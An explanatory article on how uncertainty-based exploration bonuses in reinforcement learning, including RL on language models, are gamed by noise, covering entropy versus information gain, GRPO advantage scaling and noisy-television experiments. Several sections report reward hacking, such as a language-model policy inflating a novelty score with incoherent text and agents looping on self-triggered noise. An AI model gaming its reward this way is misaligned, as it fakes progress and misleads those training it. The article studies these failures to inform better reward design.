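# How exploration bonuses for uncertainty are gamed by noisy or degenerate outputs

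## Exploration, uncertainty rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, is added to the task reward when the agent reaches states or produces outputs that are new, surprising or uncertain.

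The bonus is a response to an old dilemma. An agent can exploit, which means taking the action with the best record so far, or explore, which means trying something else in case it turns out better. Suppose a gambler has pulled one slot machine ten times and won four, and has pulled its neighbour twice and won nothing. The first machine has the better record, but two pulls are thin evidence, and a gambler who never goes back may spend the whole night at the worse machine. On the other hand, every pull that goes on finding out is a pull that doesn't go on winning. An exploration bonus tilts the choice by paying a little for the neglected option:

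total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The weight β sets how much the novelty bonus counts relative to the task reward. Count-based bonuses shrink as the agent revisits a state. Prediction-error bonuses use a second model to predict the agent's next observation, and they reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. The choice of β matters for both kinds. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with a badly chosen weight, the bonus can distract the agent from its task and leave it doing worse than it would with the task reward alone.

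The designer wants information, but the two bonuses use measurable proxies for it, a visit count and a forecast error.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. If a coin's bias is unknown, a hundred tosses with ninety heads leave little doubt that it favours heads. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the source itself. If a coin is known to be fair, a hundred tosses don't help predict the next one.

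Entropy puts a number on unpredictability. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, so rare outcomes are more surprising, and entropy is the average surprise over the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. Because entropy depends only on the probabilities, it can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin of unknown bias. Someone who knows nothing about the bias gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss, so both tosses have an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though only the toss of the unknown coin reveals anything about the coin itself. Information gain, the expected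 reduction in uncertainty about the world from an observation, does distinguish them.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model is itself a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has produced so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Llama 3, for instance, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the entropy of its next-token distribution would be 11.8 nats if all were equally likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that adding a token to a text has only one possible result, unlike actions in the usual setting, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A language model can therefore produce noise itself,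 without having to find a source in its surroundings as a game-playing agent may have to.

The policy normally receives its reward once, at the end of the answer. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, often the model before this stage of training. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty discourages the policy from drifting into strange text to gain reward.

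Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero in this way. The KL weight was only 0.001, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the current policy. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is also the usual starting point for experiments on exploration in language models. For each question it samples a group of n answers (16 in their case) and turns the rewards r₁, …, rₙ into advantages:

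Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Say 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so an evenly split group teaches the most.

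Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bonus. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong and one of them earns a novelty bonus of 0.01. That answer gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what a correct answer received in the example above. A bonus of 0.0001 would give the same advantage, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the bonus. Reducing β therefore does not help in a group like this. *ExTra* (2026), which presents a training method with a novelty reward, adds that reward after the normalisation and gives it only to correct answers.

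Researchers often score a model on repeated attempts at one problem. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Majority voting instead takes the most common final answer among the samples. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%, but majority voting will usually fail on that problem if the wrong answers tend to agree. Voting helps when the right answer is already the model's most likely answer. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero scored 77.9% with single answers and 86.7% with voting.

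### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for control. Goodhart's law generalises this to say that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise the proxy. For example, test scores are a fair guide to what pupils know as long as teachers teach the subject. If a school's funding depends on the scores, teachers will drill past papers, and the scores will rise faster than the knowledge. The usual classification counts four forms of the law, and they share a feature with this example, where the link between scores and knowledge held for ordinary teaching but nobody had checked whether it held for teaching aimed at the scores.

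In reinforcement learning the same thing is called reward hacking, where the agent raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, or at its expense. Yang and colleagues retell a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, and it ended up circling a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly and never finishing the race.

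An uncertainty bonus is particularly simple to game because unpredictable output is easy to produce. Some novelty bonuses for language models treat improbable tokens as novel, and Yang and colleagues observe that a model can inflate such a score by generating incoherent text. Such text is a degenerate output because it scores as uncertain or novel but contains nothing useful. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move toward such output if the penalty's weight is large enough relative to β.

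Much of RLVR's appeal is that it is hard to game. Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. For general helpfulness, which they had no program to check, they did use a reward model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because training against it for longer risked reward hacking. An exploration bonus makes the reward easier to game because, as Yang and colleagues argue, every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

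### Entropy collapse

That risk can be worth accepting because, without intervention, RLVR policies tend to stop exploring early. In this problem, called entropy collapse, the policy becomes nearly deterministic long before it has learned all it could. Studies of GRPO-style training consistently report it, according to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). The entropy is usually averaged over the tokens of the sampled answers.

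Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured how entropy changed during reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters. Entropy appears to have started at about 0.37 nats per token, and it was 0.018 after GRPO with four updates per batch of samples. The exponential of entropy gives an effective number of options, so the model went from roughly 1.4 options per token to 1.02. Most tokens in a mathematical derivation are nearly certain, so the small initial average came from the minority of places where the model could continue in more than one way, and hardly any of those were left after training.

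This happens because sampling favours tokens that are already probable. When such a token appears in a correct answer, the advantage-weighted update raises its probability further and lowers that of all the alternatives, including ones that would have led to an equally correct answer. Jin and colleagues tested this by training separately on non-negative and non-positive advantages. Entropy fell to 0.015 nats with only the non-negative advantages and ended at 0.88 nats with only the non-positive ones.

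A collapsed policy struggles to learn from problems it cannot yet solve. The reward is sparse, and Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning. At 90% reliability per step, a fifty-step argument is correct about once in 200 attempts. Finding that one attempt requires varied samples. If the policy produces the same wrong answer in all 16 samples of a group, all the advantages are zero and training on that problem stops. Some of this loss of variety shows up in pass@k. In the four-update run of Jin and colleagues, average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 43.8% to 72.1% while pass@64 fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, however, pass@64 rose slightly, from 68.4% to 71.3%.

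The bleakest account of collapse comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Across many runs without any intervention they found that entropy H and benchmark performance R followed a simple curve:

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the runs. On this curve a model pays for performance with entropy. Once H reaches zero there is nothing left to spend, and performance stops at b − a, a ceiling that one can predict in advance. The obvious remedy is to add the policy's own entropy to the objective as a bonus, with a small weight, and this was among the first things researchers tried. Jin and colleagues used a version that switches on only when entropy falls below its starting level. Their model finished at 0.31 nats and scored 45.4% on average over the mathematics benchmarks, against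 45.0% for plain GRPO. That is a very small gain, but it does suggest that a model can improve without spending its entropy, and so that the curve describes untreated runs and isn't a law of learning.

Researchers disagree about how much entropy matters for performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites several studies in which lowering entropy improved results. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six RLVR objectives on two model sizes, with one training run each, and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One objective drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71% of MATH500. Their explanation is that average entropy combines different kinds of change. Entropy can fall because the model has stopped making certain errors, because it has settled on one wording for a solution, or because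 it has lost a second correct method. An exploration bonus is meant to prevent only the last of these, but a bonus on total entropy counteracts all three equally. Its weight, β, must also be chosen carefully, since too large a value pushes the policy towards randomness (entropy explosion).

Exploration bonuses address a real problem, but a policy can easily collect them without solving it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this conflict with a toy machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to inspection or play mode. In inspection mode, the agent learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays dark. In play mode, the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring, but the display keeps running,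 showing digits that follow the agent's button presses and colours that appear at random. The agent already knows the rule that generates both.

The first reading gives 1.39 nats of surprise in both modes. After that, the dark display gives none, while the live one gives another 0.69 nats at every update. Viteri and colleagues prove that under a reward for surprise, every optimal policy skips the inspection, however patient the agent is, and that a count-based bonus has the same result over any horizon of 64 steps or more. An agent that skips the inspection can't get the answer by waiting, because an alarm that has been silent so far may still ring later. The agents watch coloured noise because that is the best policy under these rewards, not because they failed to find it.

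## Unpredictability and information gain

At the toy machine, a bonus for knowledge should reward the agent for finding out about the alarm but not for watching the random colours, whose rule it already knows. Information theory lets us calculate the difference exactly.

### The entropy identity

Let y be the outcome that the agent is about to observe, and let θ stand for whatever it doesn't know about the source of that outcome, such as the bias of a coin. In machine learning θ usually means the parameters of a model. The agent has beliefs p(θ), and averaging over them gives its prediction p(y). Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects the observation to reduce the entropy of its beliefs about θ:

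information gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes. This form is awkward to compute, because θ may consist of millions of numbers. However, the joint probability of θ and y factors in two ways, p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y), and therefore

p(θ | y) / p(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y)

Taking logarithms and averaging over θ and y turns the left side into the information gain and the right side into H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]. The result is

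H(y) = information gain + E[H(y | θ)]

Predictive entropy equals information gain plus the entropy expected to remain if the agent knew the true θ.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used this rearrangement in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) to choose which examples a person should label for a model. Their method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), needs only the entropies of the labels, which are easy to calculate for a yes-or-no label. It selects examples where the overall prediction is uncertain but each setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, so the settings must disagree. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that BALD's score is the same quantity as Dennis Lindley's expected information gain, from 1956, and the "query-by-committee" score of other active-learning work.

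Coins show how far apart the terms can be. All figures are in nats per flip.

| Coin | Predictive entropy | Expected remaining entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unknown bias, every value equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| The same coin after 5 heads in 10 flips | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| The same coin after 50 heads in 100 flips | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

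For the coin of unknown bias, the remaining entropy is the average of −θ log θ − (1−θ) log(1−θ) over all values of θ from 0 to 1, which is exactly one half. After ten flips, the agent's beliefs are concentrated around a fair coin, and the average rises to 1/7 + 1/8 + … + 1/12 = 0.653. From there, the information gain shrinks roughly as 1/(2n), where n is the number of flips. An entropy reward is 0.693 in every row and would stay the same however many more flips were made.

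Predictive entropy is a safe substitute for information gain only when the noise is equally strong everywhere. The remaining entropy is then a constant, so both measures rank the options in the same order. Houlsby and colleagues note that maximum entropy sampling relies on this, and that the method can keep querying the noisiest regions when the noise varies.

### What common bonuses measure

Few exploration bonuses compute either side of the identity directly. In the formulas below, s′ is the next state, a hat marks a learned estimate, and N̂ is an estimated visit count.

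| Bonus | Formula | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² | Both terms, plus errors from a model that fits badly |
| Noise-corrected error | ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² − λσ̂² | The information-gain term, if the noise estimate σ̂² is right |
| Policy entropy | −Σ π(a) log π(a) | Randomness in the agent's own choices |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of f₁(s, a), …, fₖ(s, a) | The information-gain term, approximately |
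| Pseudo-count | 1/N̂(s) or its square root | Rarity, which often falls along with information gain |
| Random network distillation | ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖² | Unfamiliarity, measured on an arbitrary target |

Prediction error is the oldest of these. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) splits the expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the source. Bias is systematic error, such as that of a network too small to represent the pattern. Variance comes from limited data and is the only part worth seeking, but the agent observes only the sum. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a prediction of one half has a squared error of 0.25 for every coin in the first table. For the fair coin, all of this error is noise. For the coin of unknown bias, 0.167 is noise and 0.083 is the variance of the agent's beliefs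 about its chance of heads, which falls to 0.019 after ten flips.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues therefore train the predictor to estimate the noise too, and subtract that estimate from the reward. The subtraction has the same form as the identity, but the agent has to learn the noise estimate. Hou, An and Du (2025) object in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that most methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty need either strong assumptions about the states or a lot of data, so noise can dominate early exploration.

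Ensemble disagreement comes closest to measuring information gain, the quantity the designer wants. The designer trains several predictors from different starting points and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. If two predictors give a coin probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of landing heads, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each predictor alone has 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is an estimate of information gain. If both give 0.5, the difference is zero. The bonus therefore disappears once the predictors have learned that a source is random, because they agree about it. But a handful of networks trained on the same data can also agree on a mistake, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Count Counts* that training several large language models just to compare them is prohibitively expensive.

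Policy entropy is different because it describes the agent's choices rather than the world. The agent draws its action from known probabilities, so the draw reveals nothing about θ, and all of the entropy is remaining entropy. Any information comes from what happens after the action. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a language model solves a self-contained problem, only the reward is left to learn about, since each added token fully determines the resulting text. A policy that can word the same wrong answer in a hundred ways has high entropy, but the checker's verdict on all of them is predictable.

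For their own bonus, Zhang and colleagues estimate visit counts with a network trained on coin flips. Each time a state occurs, they pair it with a new random list of +1s and −1s and train the network to predict the list from the state. The best prediction for a state that has occurred n times is the average of its n lists. The mean square of this average is 1/n, so the size of the network's output gives the estimated count, N̂. They treat 1/N̂ as the uncertainty about the reward at each token, add it up along the answer, and use the square root of the total as the bonus. Using 1/N̂ is sensible for a coin, since the information gain also falls in proportion to 1/n. However, a count doesn't reflect what the agent knew beforehand, so the first flips of a coin known to be fair would get the same bonus as those of any other coin. The count also stays low forever if the noise produces a new state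 every time and the estimator doesn't group those states together.

Random network distillation removes randomness from the prediction target. The designer fixes a network f with random weights, trains a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits, and uses the prediction error as the exploration bonus. A given state always has the same target, so the remaining entropy is zero and more training can, in principle, remove the error. But predicting the outputs of an arbitrary network has no use in itself. The error is useful only because it tends to be large on states unlike the earlier ones, and fresh random images can produce large errors for the same reason.

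### Knowledge-seeking agents

The cleanest theoretical comparison between paying for entropy and paying for information gain comes from work on agents that have no task reward at all. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed the first of these in 2011, an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It keeps a collection of hypotheses about its environment, gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), and predicts the next observation e with the weighted mixture

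ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

After the observation, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), which is Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted well gain weight. In the "universal" version, the collection holds every environment a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. Nobody can run such an agent exactly, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

What the agent does depends on how one defines knowledge. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, sets out the two main definitions. The Shannon agent earns −log ξ(e), the surprise of the observation, and its expected reward is the entropy of the mixture. The KL agent earns the drop in the entropy of its weights, and its expected reward works out as the average KL divergence between the individual hypotheses and the mixture. The entropy identity connects the two:

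H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

Suppose the environment also contains a generator that emits one of 1,000 symbols at random at each step, and every hypothesis describes it correctly. All the hypotheses then make the same prediction as the mixture, so every KL term is zero and the KL agent earns nothing by watching. The Shannon agent earns log 1,000 = 6.9 nats at every step, whereas finding out which of two equally likely hypotheses is true would earn it 0.69 nats once. A generator with enough symbols can give the Shannon agent more reward per step than anything else in the environment.

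Over its whole life, the KL agent's expected gains also can't add up to more than the entropy of its initial beliefs, which is 4.6 nats for 100 equally likely hypotheses. Entropy rewards have no such limit, because noise stays unpredictable no matter how often the agent observes it.

In a deterministic world each hypothesis predicts a single outcome, so every H(ν) is zero and the two agents have the same one-step reward. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) report a theorem that both agents' policies converge to the best achievable value in all deterministic computable environments. For random environments, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the KL agent does not treat noise as information and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't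 take. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter saw the same contrast in small simulated mazes.

Like noise, a small detail in how probabilities are handled can mislead the Shannon agent. Leike and Hutter give an example with two hypotheses and two actions. The first action tells the hypotheses apart, but 90% of the time the environment ends and produces no observation. The second action ends the environment only half the time, and otherwise always produces the same symbol. If the agent leaves the chance of an ending out of its probabilities, so that they no longer add up to one, the first action scores 0.30 nats and the second 0.35. The agent then prefers the second action, from which it learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes this false reward for uncertainty.

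### Learnable but worthless information

A reward for information gain deals with noise, but it rewards information regardless of its importance. Suppose a book contains a million random digits. For an agent that hasn't read it, each digit has an entropy of log 10 = 2.3 nats. The printed digits are fixed, so they are part of θ, and reading one removes all uncertainty about it. All 2.3 nats therefore count as information gain. Reading the whole book earns 2.3 million nats, while learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question earns 0.69, even if a life depends on it. The bonus runs out when the agent finishes the book, but the world contains many more facts of this sort.

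Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that the gap can be infinite. In their example, a learner has to predict an unknown curve between 0 and 1, and points on the curve are related only if they lie close together. The learner measures the curve at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². When M is large, these points are almost unrelated, so each measurement yields about 0.35 nats of information about the curve. As M grows, the total grows without limit, while the information about the stretch between 0 and 1 falls to zero. They found a similar problem in practice. As the pool of unlabelled examples grew, it contained more unusual examples, BALD favoured them, and the model's accuracy got worse.

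Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about predictions that someone wants:

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y* | x, x*)]

Here x is the candidate example, y is its label, and y* is the label of a target example x*, drawn at random from the examples the model will be given. I is mutual information, the same quantity as information gain, but here measured between two labels. The book of digits has an EPIG of zero unless the task involves the digits. Houlsby and colleagues had earlier suggested a related correction, dividing θ into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters and counting only information about the parameters of interest.

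Aslanides and colleagues' KL agent shows the problem on a small scale. It found the tile that dispensed reward but ignored it and kept exploring. After 440 steps it had seen more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because its model kept a separate running estimate for each tile.

### Encrypted text and unanswerable questions

Encrypted text is harder to classify because its predictability depends on the reasoner's computing power. Suppose someone encrypts a long English text with a 128-bit key. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every key, and only one would produce English. The key holds at most 88.7 nats of information for that reasoner, and once it has the key, the rest of the message is about as predictable as ordinary English. A neural network has no practical way to search 2¹²⁸ keys. If the cipher is good, each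 byte is equally likely to be any of 256 values to the network, and its entropy stays at 5.5 nats.

Whether the text is learnable therefore depends on the learner. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines reducible uncertainty in terms of the learning method actually in use and the data the learner will receive, rather than assuming an ideal Bayesian reasoner. By that definition, the network can learn nothing from the ciphertext, so the ciphertext should receive no bonus.

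A question with no determinate answer, such as how many grains of sand make a heap, also produces high entropy when a model's sampled answers are spread over many numbers. The information gain is zero because the agent will never observe an outcome that settles the question. A designer could force an outcome by asking an annotator to pick a number, but the agent would then learn only that annotator's habits. Ensemble disagreement can fail here as an estimate of information gain. Five networks may give five different answers indefinitely because no data exist that would make them agree, and the estimated gain will stay large even though the true gain is zero.

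### Useful information

These cases suggest that information gain is itself a proxy. It measures how much the agent learns and leaves out whether the knowledge is of any use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a definition that includes use. It starts from a decision, with a loss ℓ(a, z) for taking action a when the truth is z, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action:

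h = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

The value of new data is the expected fall in h, the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve given its current beliefs. h is the entropy if the agent assigns a probability to each outcome and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave the true one, and the variance if the agent predicts a number and its loss is the squared error.

Suppose an agent must predict the next toss of a coin and loses 1 if it is wrong. If the coin's bias is unknown, the expected loss is 1/2. After one practice toss, the agent should predict the same result again, which is right two times in three. This lowers the expected loss to 1/3, so the practice toss is worth 1/6. A practice toss of a coin known to be fair is worth nothing. If the agent will never have to predict the coin of unknown bias, a practice toss of that coin is also worth nothing, although the information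 gain is still 0.193 nats.

Houlsby and colleagues argue against always rewarding the fall in expected loss, because the loss often takes a lot of computation to evaluate, the designer may not know it in advance, and a single model may have to serve many purposes. An agent exploring for the first time is in this position because it can't yet tell which facts will matter. Information gain is then a reasonable hedge, and it is a much better proxy than entropy because pure noise yields no information gain. Trivial facts do yield it, however, so some idea of the task is necessary wherever they are plentiful.

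The information gain a model calculates can also differ from what the model will actually learn. The 0.193 nats for the coin of unknown bias is an average over all the biases it might have. If the coin is fair, the long-run reduction in predictive entropy will be zero, and if it lands heads 99% of the time, the reduction will be 0.637 nats. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found large errors of this kind even in very simple models. In its experiments, plain predictive entropy estimated the long-run reduction better than BALD did, yet BALD chose better training data. The suggested explanation is that BALD tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation, which is what matters when a learner chooses its data one step at a time.

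### Dependence on the model class

All of this assumes a clear line between what an agent could learn and what is random, and some researchers object that no such line exists in the world. A coin toss is random to someone who knows only the coin, but someone with a high-speed film of the toss could work out the result from mechanics. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of two classes of data that overlap when the learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second. The extra feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but tends to add epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

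The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the choice of features. An agent that is certain a coin is fair will calculate an information gain of zero even after ninety heads in a hundred flips, because none of its hypotheses allows for a biased coin. The opposite error is to assume a fixed bias when somebody keeps swapping the coin and past flips may be no help in predicting the next one. Aslanides and colleagues gave their KL agent two different models of a maze. With the first, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about the reward's location, and it wandered at random after finding the reward. With the second, it was also uncertain about the walls, and it explored far more.

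This is a serious objection to treating the two kinds of uncertainty as facts about the world, but a weaker objection to using them in a bonus, because the benefit of more data is well defined for a given set of observations, model and learning method. The practical danger is that the model that calculates the bonus is often not the one the designer wants to improve. A small prediction network may still predict poorly a pattern that the policy mastered long ago, or may keep making errors on something it is too small ever to learn. In either case, the agent is rewarded for the prediction network's uncertainty instead of its own.

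## Agents drawn to a noisy television

An agent that earns a bonus for wrong predictions can keep earning it indefinitely from anything that shows random pictures. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen of static and never leaves.

### From thought experiment to maze

In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) gave a learning controller a second network, a world model, and rewarded the controller when the model predicted wrongly. Once the model predicts a situation well, the reward disappears and the controller moves on, which is the "boredom" in the title. The model never learns to predict a random source, so the controller keeps being rewarded for staying there. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control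 Systems* (1991) instead rewarded improvement in the reliability of the predictions. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) retested both schemes in a grid world with a noisy region. The first failed completely, and even the second left the agent with a worse model of the grid, on average, than wandering at random did.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) compares an agent watching a screen of white noise with an agent that always stays in the dark. Neither discovers anything, because the noise is never predictable and the darkness always is. Rewarding predictability would therefore be no better than rewarding surprise.

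In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments that were mostly Atari video games. The agents did surprisingly well, and the better of the two main versions scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers saw no noise traps in those games, so they built one by putting a television into an environment.

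Burda and colleagues ran their test in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward from the task. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal in any trial, while with a curiosity bonus added it typically learned to get there every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze, along with an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. Presumably this was because an agent that stumbles on the goal finds a second lasting source of reward, which an agent driven by curiosity alone would not have.

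### Noise on demand

The extra action that lets the agent change the picture matters more than the television itself. Noise that is always present and equally strong everywhere adds about the same amount to the bonus whatever the agent does, so in principle it shouldn't change which action looks best. A noisy object in one room gives the agent a reason to stay there, while noise the agent can trigger gives it a reason to repeat one action forever, wherever it is. *CIG* (2026), which builds this kind of noise into current test environments, describes the agent as having full control over when the picture changes but none over what appears. A language model is in a similar position because it can produce random text whenever that increases its reward.

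Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, compared different kinds of noise in one maze. The agent had no task reward and saw only a small square around itself. They measured its progress by how many of four markers it reached, each behind a block. They tested BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error method that had reached superhuman scores on hard Atari games. It reached all four markers without noise, but got little further than the second when the blocks drifted at random. It also did badly when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of all frames, whatever the agent did, because the noise was so much larger than anything else it had to predict. When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, BYOL-Explore immediately began choosing that action endlessly.

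Noise can therefore impair exploration in practice even when the agent has no control over it. *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* also reports this in simulated mazes, where a small patch of random pixels on the agent's display, independent of its actions, was enough to stall a prediction-error method. In these cases, the noise obscures the useful part of the bonus. When the agent can produce noise on demand, it will earn a larger bonus by doing so than by following the useful part, even if that part is easy to detect.

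Triggered noise can also arise by accident. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and rare rewards. They used "sticky actions", which means that the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This randomness is the same everywhere and usually makes little difference, but at the boundary between two rooms it determines which room appears next, so a small random event has a large visible effect. The agent with a prediction-error bonus found the boundary and kept crossing back and forth. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

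### Three bonuses that looked safe

By 2019 researchers had several bonuses that seemed immune to noisy televisions. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested three of them against noise that the agent could trigger at will.

The first used inverse-dynamics features. A network uses the observations before and after a step to infer which action the agent took, and the agent then predicts only the features that this network extracts. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help identify the action, so the features can omit them. This was the better version in the Atari comparison above, but a remote control defeats it. A change of channel is a visible result of the agent's action, so the features are likely to include it.

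Random network distillation looked safer because a given picture always has the same target. Burda and colleagues also had good evidence for the method: in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, it averaged 8,152 points and often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But the predictor soon learns both outcomes of a random choice between two rooms, while a television with a large supply of pictures keeps showing ones that are new to the predictor.

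The third was ensemble disagreement. The predictors agree about noise only after seeing enough examples, and they need more when the noise is more varied.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues began with Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, using versions with four or six rooms. To create a noisy television, they made the otherwise unused "done" action fill about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. They measured exploration by counting the different states each agent visited. Agents using plain prediction error or random network distillation explored well without the television and very little with it, while agents using the ensemble still explored well with it.

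It did not hold up in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the agents trained on the exploration bonus alone. The extra action replaced the next frame of the game with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Agents using inverse-dynamics features, random network distillation or the ensemble all fell into the trap. The ensemble did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that random network distillation and ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty well enough when the trap contains few new states, but not when it contains many. That fits the sticky-action result, and it means that a test with simple noise is little guide to how a bonus will perform with rich noise.

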